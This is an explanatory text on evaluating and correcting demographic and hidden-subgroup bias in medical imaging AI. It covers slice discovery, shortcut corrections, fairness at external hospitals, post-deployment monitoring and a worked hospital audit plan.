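Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. The paper fits a regression model instead of analysing each group separately, and reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people. This method has to assume some regularity across the groups, so it is least reliable when a combination of attributes has an effect of its own, and finding such effects is the main reason to examine combinations.

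Sutariya and Petersen test only groups that meet a minimum size, comparing each with its opposite. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but the comparison leaves out younger men and older women, so a difference could come from sex, age or the combination.

A fixed limit, such as "no gap above 10 points", is a poor substitute for a test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows this on non-medical data, where a fixed limit flagged a small intersectional group whose interval was too wide to support the verdict, and passed a large group whose smaller gap was statistically clear. (Whether the smaller gap matters is a medical judgement.)

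A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a model performs equally well across subgroups. Experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected the same planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group's size was 5 and about 95% when it was 120. The paper recommends listing an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved, and reporting the group's size, the interval and the smallest detectable gap. Roy and colleagues note that a clean audit can also mean that the auditor examined the wrong features, and that the printed result looks the same whichever explanation is true.

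### What studies of commercial products report

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave a breakdown of patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 studies (14%) gave both the performance and the number of patients for any such group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report subgroup performance. The search ended in November 2024 and a single author carried out the review, so it may have missed some studies, though probably not enough to change the overall findings.

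A reader who has only the overall result can still calculate how bad a subgroup's result could be. Suppose a model catches 900 of 1,000 diseased patients. In the worst case, all 100 missed patients belong to the same group. If that group supplies 200 of the diseased patients, its sensitivity is 50%, and if it supplies 100, its sensitivity is zero. In general, for a group that makes up a share x of the diseased patients,

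lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Walston and colleagues apply this to Lunit Insight CXR, the product with the most studies, whose sensitivity averaged 84% in tests where 47% of the patients were women. The sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. They use the group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in men and women.

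Real models rarely concentrate all their errors in one group, so the bound is a worst case, not a forecast. A buyer can use it to see how badly a model could perform in a group and still match the published figure. For minority groups, that figure is compatible with almost any level of performance.

Walston and colleagues also checked whether others could calculate the missing results from existing data. For tuberculosis, they required 139 infected patients of each sex, enough to estimate a target sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. They estimated that 14 of 21 datasets were too small. Their standard is lenient, because a study with 139 infected patients per sex would detect a gap between 90% and 80% sensitivity only about two times in three.

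### Hidden stratification

Subgroups can also exist within a single diagnosis. "Lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and location in the lung, and a model may detect some kinds much better than others. If nobody has labelled these subsets in the data, the overall result doesn't show how the model performs on each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

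Pneumothorax shows how much this can matter. Cases without a chest drain made up 20% of the pneumothoraces in the test set, the same share as the group of 200 in the calculation above. With an overall sensitivity of 90%, a model could therefore miss half of the untreated patients. The same study includes two other examples:

| Task | Measure | All cases | Weak subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 (no chest drain) |
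| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 90.0% (subtle fractures) |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |

The hip-fracture network is the Australian one that kept its AUC of 0.99 on Badgeley and colleagues' matched test set. Passing that test for confounders did not rule out a weak subset. The subset had only 38 cases, so the interval around its 90% runs from about 76% to 96%. In the third example, part of the problem was the labels, which marked only 60% of the joints with degenerative disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this weakness is unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent.

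They describe three ways to find such subsets. An expert can list the important kinds of a disease in advance and label the test set accordingly, but this works only for the kinds the expert thinks of. An expert can instead look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did. This takes less labelling, but a rare and dangerous subset may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice.

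The third way is to let software group the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to the network's internal features for the pneumothorax cases. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors, so a person comparing them would probably have spotted the difference. On the bone and joint images, the same method did not separate the known subsets.

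### Slice discovery

Researchers now call such methods slice discovery. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

1. Run each image through a separate, general-purpose network to get a numerical description of its appearance, and compress that description.
2. Add the audited model's own prediction for the image.
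3. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from a fixed number of overlapping clusters, here 15, and estimates where they lie.
4. Fit the clusters on one set of images, assign new test images to them, and measure the model's performance in each cluster.

The last step guards against choosing groups after seeing the results. The researchers also tested the method by adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays more often when the patient was ill. The software found groups that matched the four combinations of marks, although it had no labels for either mark. An audit that used labels for only one mark missed the largest performance gaps.

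In the skin lesion images, the software found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, of which the model classified only 5% correctly. The model must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. Dividing the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age, colour and size did not reveal a comparable failure.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues then examined a model for detecting enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% between groups defined by recorded attributes and from 10% to 98% between the groups the method discovered. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because step 2 sorts patients partly by the model's own score. In the group with the lowest accuracy, about 61% of patients had an enlarged heart, and the model caught 98%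 of these cases but cleared only 2% of patients without one. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every patient in a large group a risk of 61%, a threshold of 50% would flag them all, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero and an accuracy of 61%. The discovered group's results are close to these, so it may consist of hard cases rather than reveal a fault in the model.

The discovered groups were mostly associated with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, and only weakly with sex or ethnicity. One group with a sensitivity of 10% contained many men with a high body-mass index, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. But sensitivity among all morbidly obese patients was 47%, the same as overall, so a rule based on weight alone would probably pick out the wrong people. Other groups had no recognisable common trait.

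*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem by using software to predict named attributes from the image, such as age band or image quality. The predictions are calibrated on a small set of patients whose attributes are known. A clinician can act on "poor image quality" more easily than on "cluster 6", though wrong predictions will make differences between groups harder to detect.

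Any division of a test set produces some performance gaps by chance, so slice discovery needs a control. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained. They compared the spread of AUCs between these clusters with the spread between random clusters of the same sizes and disease shares. The spread was larger for the real clusters, sometimes nearly twice as large, so chance could account for half of it or more. *GH-ESD* (2025), on general image recognition, instead checks whether the error rate rises steadily as a suspected feature becomes more pronounced, as it should if the feature causes the errors.

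Slice discovery can also guide training. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into seven cohorts by appearance, then trained models to perform equally well on all of them. Averaged over three image collections, this reduced the best method's AUC gap between demographic groups to 0.067, from 0.082 when it was trained on the demographic groups directly. The improvement was clearest for intersectional groups, which are too small to train on separately.

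Their evidence that the original model failed in some cohorts is weaker. They measured its performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which rose as malignant lesions became more common. But the score depends heavily on prevalence. In a cohort where 18.6% of the lesions were malignant, giving every lesion a risk of 18.6% would score 0.151, the same as the model. In another, where 36.4% were malignant, giving every lesion that risk would score 0.231, and the model scored 0.226. The model's weakness in these cohorts is that it barely improved on predicting the prevalence for every lesion, but the change in the Brier score between cohorts mostly reflects how common cancer was. The researchers also prove that a demographic group cannot have a higher loss than the worst cohort if each demographic group consists of whole cohorts.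 That condition fails in their data, where nearly every cohort includes both men and women.

### What a gap proves

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring performance separately in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that it is not safe to infer bias from a gap between groups or fairness from equal results. They examined causal diagrams for several ways in which groups can differ, and in none of them was the best possible predictor guaranteed to perform equally well in every group.

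Suppose that, regardless of their group, patients with mild symptoms have a 5% risk of a disease and those with severe symptoms have a 60% risk. A model predicts both risks correctly and flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 800 | 400 |
| Severe symptoms | 200 | 600 |
| Diseased patients | 160 | 380 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 120 | 360 |
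| Sensitivity | 75% | 95% |

The share of diseased patients the model misses is five times as large in group A, although every predicted risk is correct. More data or better training could not close the gap without a new predictor. The missed patients are still harmed, and a clinic might reasonably lower the threshold for everyone.

Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to match a group's mix of some control variable, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the group. In the example, group A has 80% mild and 20% severe cases. The model's sensitivity on the whole population reweighted to that mix is also 75%, so the mix of symptoms explains the whole gap. Glocker and colleagues used the same idea when they resampled X-ray test sets to equalise age and prevalence.

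The right control depends on why the groups differ, so the auditor has to state a causal assumption. Controlling for patients' characteristics works if the same characteristics carry the same risk in every group. If the disease looks the same in every group and only its prevalence differs, the auditor should control for the diagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity should then be equal across groups without further adjustment, as long as the model doesn't take group membership as an input. If the disease looks different across groups, neither control is enough.

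Controlling for a variable can also hide a model's failures. Suppose one symptom occurs almost only in group B, and the model handles it badly because the training data had few examples. Controlling for symptoms would make the gap vanish, although collecting more data could have fixed it. The problem is extreme for images when a network can tell a patient's group almost perfectly, as it can with sex on chest X-rays. The groups then barely overlap, and controlling for the image will make any gap disappear. Controlling for a few recorded variables that the auditor can justify, such as age and hospital, is safer.

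The way patients are selected for the test data can hide a gap in sensitivity between groups as well as create one. Suppose a model catches 90% of advanced cancers in both groups, but 70% of early cancers in group A and only 40% in group B. In the population, half the cancers in each group are early, so the true sensitivities are 80% and 65%. Now suppose people in group B have trouble getting a biopsy until they are very ill, so only 20% of the cancers in their test data are early. The measured sensitivity in group B is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, the same as in group A.

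If the records include the stage, comparing the groups within each stage would reveal the problem here. Otherwise, the auditor needs information from outside the dataset, such as how patients in each group come to have a biopsy.

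## Correcting shortcuts, and whether corrections hold at other hospitals

A developer who finds that a model relies on a shortcut can change the training data, the training method or the finished model's output. All three approaches can work well on patients from the original hospitals, but there is less evidence that the benefits carry over to other hospitals.

### Changing the data

Rebalancing breaks the link between a confounder and the label before training starts. The developer either draws patients from the rare combinations more often or gives them more weight in the loss. In the two-hospital example, hospital and pneumonia become independent if each patient has the weight

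weight = P(hospital) × P(label) / P(hospital and label).

Patients with pneumonia then get a weight of 0.53 at A and 8 at B. The weighted prevalence is 16% at both hospitals, so the scanner marks no longer predict pneumonia. But the 200 pneumonia patients at B now account for half of the weighted cases, and a large network can easily memorise 200 images.

Jia and colleagues avoid this repetition by generating synthetic X-rays for chosen combinations of disease and patient group, and by editing real X-rays to change either one. They trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. Compared with a generator that controlled only the disease, their method reduced the largest AUC gap between age groups by 36% and between racial groups by 44%, while average AUC hardly changed. This is one of the better results for a correction at a new hospital, although the baseline also used synthetic data, so the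 percentages do not measure the gain over real images alone.

### Changing the training

A network can do badly on a small group while its average loss stays low. GroupDRO calculates the loss separately for each group and gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for training. It trains one network, then gives extra weight to the patients whom that network misclassified and trains again. Those patients include the ones for whom the shortcut led to the wrong prediction, but also ones with wrong labels.

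Other methods try to remove information about the confounder from the network's features. In adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the confounder from these features, while training adjusts the network's earlier layers to make that prediction harder. Feature disentanglement divides the features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the confounder, and adds a penalty to the loss when they are statistically dependent.

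Müller and Berens compared these methods on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the disease and sex as the confounder, and on retinal scans, with drusen (deposits under the retina) as the disease and an artificial noise pattern as the confounder. In the training data, the confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. They also built an "inverted" test set in which it matched in only 5%. The AUCs were:

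| Correction | X-rays, original test set | X-rays, inverted | Retinal scans, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of dependence. Rebalancing combined with distance correlation was the most consistent method across all the datasets. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes instead of three.

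On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was practically as good as the combined method. A simple classifier could still predict sex from the rebalanced network's disease features 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the combined method, so the network encoded sex without losing much accuracy.

The networks relied more on the shortcut as confounding increased. On the retinal scans, the corrections helped little until about 90% of the patients with the noise pattern had the disease. When sex was the confounder on the X-rays, some methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A hospital with milder confounding should therefore expect smaller gains. The benchmark also tested only one known confounder at a time, but a network that loses one shortcut can switch to another.

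### When the age mix changes

Kurian and colleagues tested several corrections while making the training patients younger and the test patients older. For the enlarged-heart task, GroupDRO reduced the change in true and false positive rates per decade of age from 32% to 21% when the training and test patients had the same mix of ages. When the mixes differed most, the change was 36%, worse than with no correction. Showing the network equal numbers of patients of every age gave 31% when the mixes matched and 38% when they differed most. This resampling doesn't equalise how common the disease is at each age, so the association between age and disease remains.

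The proposed method penalises the linear trend of error with age. It measures each patient's error after one pass through the data, fits a straight line to those errors against age, separately for diseased and healthy patients, and then adds the squared slope to the loss in each batch. Patients far from the line get less weight, and the penalty shrinks when a batch covers a narrow range of ages. Averaged over three degrees of age shift, the change per decade fell from 32.3% to 20.8% for enlarged hearts and from 17.9% to 7.8% for fluid around the lungs. JTT lowered the AUC by about 0.03 on both tasks, roughly ten or more times as much as the proposed method did.

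### Changing the output

A separate threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity without changing any patient's score, whereas recalibration changes the scores. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) starts from the observation that ordinary training calibrates each group to its own prevalence. If 75% of patients with a chest drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, a network that detects drains will give high scores to patients with drains and low scores to those without.

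They remove this difference by recalibrating both groups as if the condition were equally common in each. In odds, with a common prevalence of 50%, the adjustment is

new odds = predicted odds / the group's odds in the training data.

A patient with a drain and a predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4, which the correction lowers to 4/3, a risk of 57%. A patient without a drain and a predicted risk of 40% has odds of 2/3, which the correction raises to 2, a risk of 67%. After the correction, the patient without the drain ranks higher.

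Kina and Petersen tested an ordinary network on CheXpert images. Its AUC was 0.995 when the drain agreed with the diagnosis and 0.23 when it disagreed. After recalibration, both were 0.73. The network's features therefore still contained signs of the disease, and much of the error came from how the last layers combined them. This result is useful for hospitals that build on foundation models they cannot retrain. With one such model, though, the correction overshot, giving 0.76 when the drain agreed and 0.87 when it disagreed.

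The test set had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing at prediction time whether each patient has a drain. Recalibration also normally keeps the patients within each group in the same order. It can stop undrained patients from ranking below drained ones, but it cannot make the network better at telling which undrained patients have a collapsed lung. A variant that penalises differences between the groups' average scores during training needs drain labels only for the training images.

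### Fairness at home and elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that treats groups equally at one hospital does so at others. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four X-ray labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. For each network they measured the gap in underdiagnosis between two groups and how well a probe could predict the attribute from the network's features.

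Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Comparing many networks gives stronger evidence than probing one, but it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the correct use of a real risk factor such as age.

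Corrections worked well on held-out patients from the same hospital. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups (correlation −0.85 for age).

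Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC on the original collection also had a higher AUC on the others, but fairness did not transfer reliably. The correlation between networks' fairness gaps on the original collection and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid and age, but among the 16 combinations of label and attribute it was negative in five and only weakly positive in three.

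A gap between groups can appear when a model moves to a new hospital. A network trained on CheXpert to recognise "no finding" underdiagnosed men and women at equal rates on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The researchers also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, the network that encoded the least information about the attribute had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than the network with the smallest gap at the developer's own hospital. Adversarial training did best among the methods. The 42 comparisons share networks and test images, so there are far fewer than 42 independent tests.

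### Why fairness fails to transfer

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use causal diagrams to explain why a model that is fair at one site may not be fair at another. If sensitivity and false positive rates are equal across groups at one site, they stay equal at a new site as long as patients in the same group with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of inputs at both sites, even if the age mix and prevalence differ. If the inputs for these patients also change, the error rates are not guaranteed to stay equal.

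Researchers trained a network to identify skin conditions from 12,024 American telemedicine cases and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data. To find out what differed between the sites, they compared one part of the data at a time, weighting the patients so that the factors that influence that part were the same at both sites. They found differences in the age mix, in the prevalence of three conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same diagnosis.

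A second experiment showed that a correction can widen the gap between patient groups when a model is used in a new setting. The researchers trained a model on records from general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, then used it in cardiac units of the same hospital. They adjusted the predictions so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but increased it from about 7 to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The adjustment did not suit the cardiac units because their patients differed from those in the general units in age, other illnesses and treatments.

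These tests need data from the new site and a correct causal diagram. They can miss a change when there are few patients, so finding no change doesn't guarantee that a correction will transfer.

### Whether to remove demographic information

Yang and colleagues' results support training networks to discard demographic information. This may help partly because race often predicts disease through income or access to care, and that link varies from place to place.

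Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give a general rule for complete removal, which the earlier example of a model blind to race illustrated. Because such a model flags the same share of every group,

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |prevalence in A − prevalence in B|.

All of that error may fall on one group.

A milder approach makes the features uninformative about group only among patients with the same diagnosis. This equalises sensitivity and false positive rates and, unlike removing group information completely, still works when prevalence changes. However, it rules out calibration within each group when prevalence differs between groups. If severity also differs, it can make patients with severe disease in one group look like patients with mild disease in another.

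Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on non-medical data as well as X-rays. On a standard income-prediction dataset, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.28 in error rates between groups. When they removed as much group information as they could, the AUC fell to 0.79 and the gap widened to 0.40. The milder approach gave an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08, but on a crime dataset it widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

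Equalising errors can also make the model worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down. If a model's sensitivity is 85% in one group and 78% in another, a correction that produces 76% in both closes the gap by missing more disease in each. Reducing one gap can also widen another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a correction for a pneumonia model reduced the excess of false alarms among women but widened the sensitivity gap, because sensitivity improved more for men.

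Reducing a network's use of an unstable association can help it at new hospitals, but removing the association completely does harm when prevalence really differs between groups. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information accurately, and they suspect that the benefits in earlier studies came from this partial removal. Jones and Glocker suggest that a medical expert judge each causal path from the group attribute to the data as fair or unfair. The fairest model is then the one that performs best on data without the unfair paths. Such data may not exist, and experts may disagree about a path, but this approach avoids discarding a real risk factor along with a shortcut.

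### What external validation can show

Testing at another hospital is the usual way to check a model, corrected or not. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 27 had tested their models at another hospital, with a median drop in accuracy of 0.064. No study had tested a bias correction prospectively. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at outside sites, though sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests.

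If specificity falls at a new hospital but AUC doesn't, the scores have probably shifted and a new threshold may be enough. If AUC falls too, the cause could be a shortcut that no longer works, harder patients or different labels. Training a network at the new hospital helps to separate these explanations, because if it does well there, the task itself is not harder. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on Spanish images did well on Spanish images, which strengthened the case that their other networks had learned shortcuts.

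A stable score at an outside hospital is weaker evidence than it seems because both hospitals may share the shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. An outside hospital is a good test for a given confounder only if the confounder's link to the disease is absent or different there.

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate outside performance without outside data. They randomly rearrange the pixels within each image, the points in each heart trace, or the words and letters in each clinical note. The result means nothing to a doctor, but an image keeps its mix of bright and dark pixels, which depends partly on the scanner. They then train a new model on the shuffled data. If it beats chance, the original model may have used the same clues, so they subtract the excess:

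estimated outside AUC = AUC at home − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5.

| Data and outside test | AUC at home | AUC on shuffled data | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
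| Heart traces | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Over all 13 datasets, the internal AUC averaged 0.20 above the external AUC, and the estimate averaged 0.04 below it. Pooling data from different hospitals did not solve the problem. A network trained on both MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection had an AUC of 0.69 on CheXpert, compared with 0.73 for one trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia network had likewise improved far more on its own combined test set than in Indiana.

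The subtraction is a rule of thumb, since AUCs from different clues aren't additive. In the two-hospital example, one network combines the hospital with real lung signs. If shuffling left only the hospital detectable, the formula would estimate that network's AUC as 0.89 − 0.76 + 0.5, or 0.63, but the network would reach 0.80 at a third hospital with a single type of scanner. The estimate for heart traces was too low by a similar amount. The method also counts real disease signs as bias if they change the overall brightness, and it misses shortcuts that leave the brightness unchanged. A shuffled AUC far above 0.5 is therefore a good reason to investigate a dataset, but not a substitute for testing at another hospital.

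### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes an outside test can still fail later. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that patient populations drift over years or decades, so a model that performs equitably on past data may behave differently in use. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, also list new scanners, new image-reconstruction software and heart-trace recorders with different sampling rates as sources of change. They recommend tracking ranking, calibration and error rates at the decision threshold for each important subgroup, and deciding in advance what action each warning will trigger.

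Different changes affect different measures. If a disease becomes more common but looks the same, AUC doesn't change while the model underestimates risk. The ratio of observed to expected cases detects this. It was 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, meaning that 23% more cases occurred than the model predicted. A new scanner can change the scores on its first day of use, so a hospital can compare the share of patients flagged on each machine without waiting for diagnoses. A change in practice is harder to detect because it can also alter the labels. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the illness never develops, the alert will be recorded as a false alarm.

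Before relying on a model, a hospital can run it silently alongside ordinary care, as Schrouff and colleagues suggest, and then retrain or adjust it on local data if necessary. Corrections also need monitoring, because some, such as recalibration by group, depend on prevalences that may change.

Monitoring detects problems more slowly in small patient groups. Suppose a model's sensitivity in one group falls from 90% to 80%. Even if the hospital knew the old figure exactly, it would need about 85 patients with the disease from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At ten such patients a month, that would take more than eight months.

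## Planning a bias audit from start to finish

A hospital that needs eight months of cases to notice a fall in sensitivity should look for faults before it switches a model on. Somebody has to choose the tests, set the pass marks and have the authority to act on the results. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this, adapted from a framework by Raji and colleagues for checking whether an organisation's AI follows the organisation's own principles. The paper illustrates the procedure with an audit of a network that detects hip fractures.

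### The stages of an audit

In the scoping stage, the auditors write down the tool's intended use: which patients it is for, who will use it and what happens after a flag. In the hip-fracture case, a flag led to admission under the orthopaedic team and more scans if necessary. They also write down the intended impact, such as faster surgery, and any outcome so bad that it should never occur. (In ordinary medicine, the usual example is an operation on the wrong limb.)

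Next the auditors map the clinical pathway and list the ways each step could fail, a method that engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. They score each failure for severity and frequency and combine the scores into a risk priority number. In the hip-fracture audit both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and frequency ranged from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). The method also allows a score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the hip-fracture auditors dropped it because most of the failures were hard to notice and would have scored the same. The risk priority number only ranks risks so that the auditors know where to spend their time, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value of it as safe.

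The auditors then collect documents, including a description of each dataset, a summary of the model, a diagram of how data reach it and the results of earlier tests. They should also get at least a table of prevalence in the training data by site, scanner and patient group, because a search for confounders depends on how the label varied between hospitals in training. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority because a deep network can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail in use. That is a good reason not to count errors there, but it doesn't apply to a search for confounders.

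An auditor starts testing by looking for common features among the false positives and false negatives. A correct output also counts as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because this suggests the model will make errors on other cases. In the hip-fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors. The auditors then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Auditors also test subgroups chosen beforehand and deliberately change the inputs to see what makes the model fail. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as hypotheses to confirm in a larger sample.

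In the reflection stage, the auditors decide how to respond to their findings. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or change the instructions for use. A hospital can't change the model, but it can add a human check, stop using the tool for some patients or withdraw it. Moving a group of patients to a different care pathway can protect them, but it can also create a two-tier service if that pathway is worse. Withdrawal can also do harm if staff have come to depend on the tool. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital removes the tool at once. The audit ends with a summary report and a date for the next audit. Hospitals should also report near misses to the regulator, because another hospital may not have the safeguard that prevented the harm.

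### What the main instruments add

Several published tools help with parts of this work. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, present the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, developed through votes by up to 194 people from 25 countries and a final consensus meeting. Eighteen cover what dataset creators should document, and the other 11 are for people who use the data. The documentation should include how patients came to be in the dataset, which groups are missing, whether gaps in the records differ between groups, and known measurement faults, such as pulse oximeters that read too high on dark skin. Much of this cannot be reconstructed from the data alone. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist, and they regard missing documentation as a limitation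 in itself.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies of prediction models, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. "Risk of bias" is used here in the statistical sense of systematic error in the estimate of the model's performance, so a sound study of an unfair model can still rate well. None of the 34 questions mentions subgroups or confounders by name, although Moons and colleagues write that they built fairness into all four parts of the tool.

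The questions do catch several of the faults described in earlier sections. One question is whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to run, which is a problem for a sepsis model that uses doctors' orders for antibiotics. Another is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. Most public X-ray collections fail this, because the label comes from a radiologist looking at the same image.

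*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline for complete, accurate and transparent reporting of studies that develop or test a prediction model. An auditor needs such a report to answer the PROBAST+AI questions, but a report can follow the guideline faithfully and still describe a badly confounded model. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline that the *BMJ* published in 2025, is the broadest of the four instruments. It applies the principles in its name (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) from the design of a tool to its monitoring, and is useful for checking that a plan has no large gaps. None of the four replaces a test on patients, and the auditors still have to set the pass marks.

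### A worked audit

Suppose hospital C is considering a tool that moves likely pneumonia cases to the front of the chest X-ray queue. Its developer trained the network on X-rays from hospitals A and B in the earlier example, where pneumonia prevalence is 30% and 2%, respectively. The brochure lists a pooled AUC of 0.89 and, at a 10% risk threshold, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 69%. Nobody knows yet that the network combines real lung signs with scanner marks that reveal the hospital. The three hospitals and the developer agree to audit the tool together.

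The intended use is to order the queue for adults. A radiologist reads every image in the end, so the main harm is delay, and a patient whom the tool misses may wait until the next day. The auditors list the hospital, the scanner model, portable or fixed equipment, the ward, visible tubes, age, sex and ethnicity as suspect attributes. Because software took the labels from radiology reports, radiologists will check every positive label in the test data and a random sample of the negative ones. The auditors then score the failures they can think of:

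| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the hospital, so pneumonia patients at low-prevalence hospitals wait | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The score reflects tubes and other signs of treatment, so untreated patients wait | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The tool flags so many X-rays that the order of the queue means little | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Children's X-rays reach the tool | 3 | 1 | 3 |

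A screen of the training data supports the top row, because the hospital has both high utility and high detectability.

Before anyone runs the tool, the auditors fix the plan. Telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 diseased patients per group, so they collect 10,000 new X-rays each from A and B and 2,500 from C, where prevalence is 10%. That should give 3,000, 200 and 250 cases. They set three limits:

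- At every hospital, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 80%. With 200 cases, the tool has to catch 172.
- At every hospital, specificity must be at least 60%, or too many healthy patients will jump the queue.
- When the auditors match healthy and diseased patients by hospital, the AUC may fall by at most 0.03.

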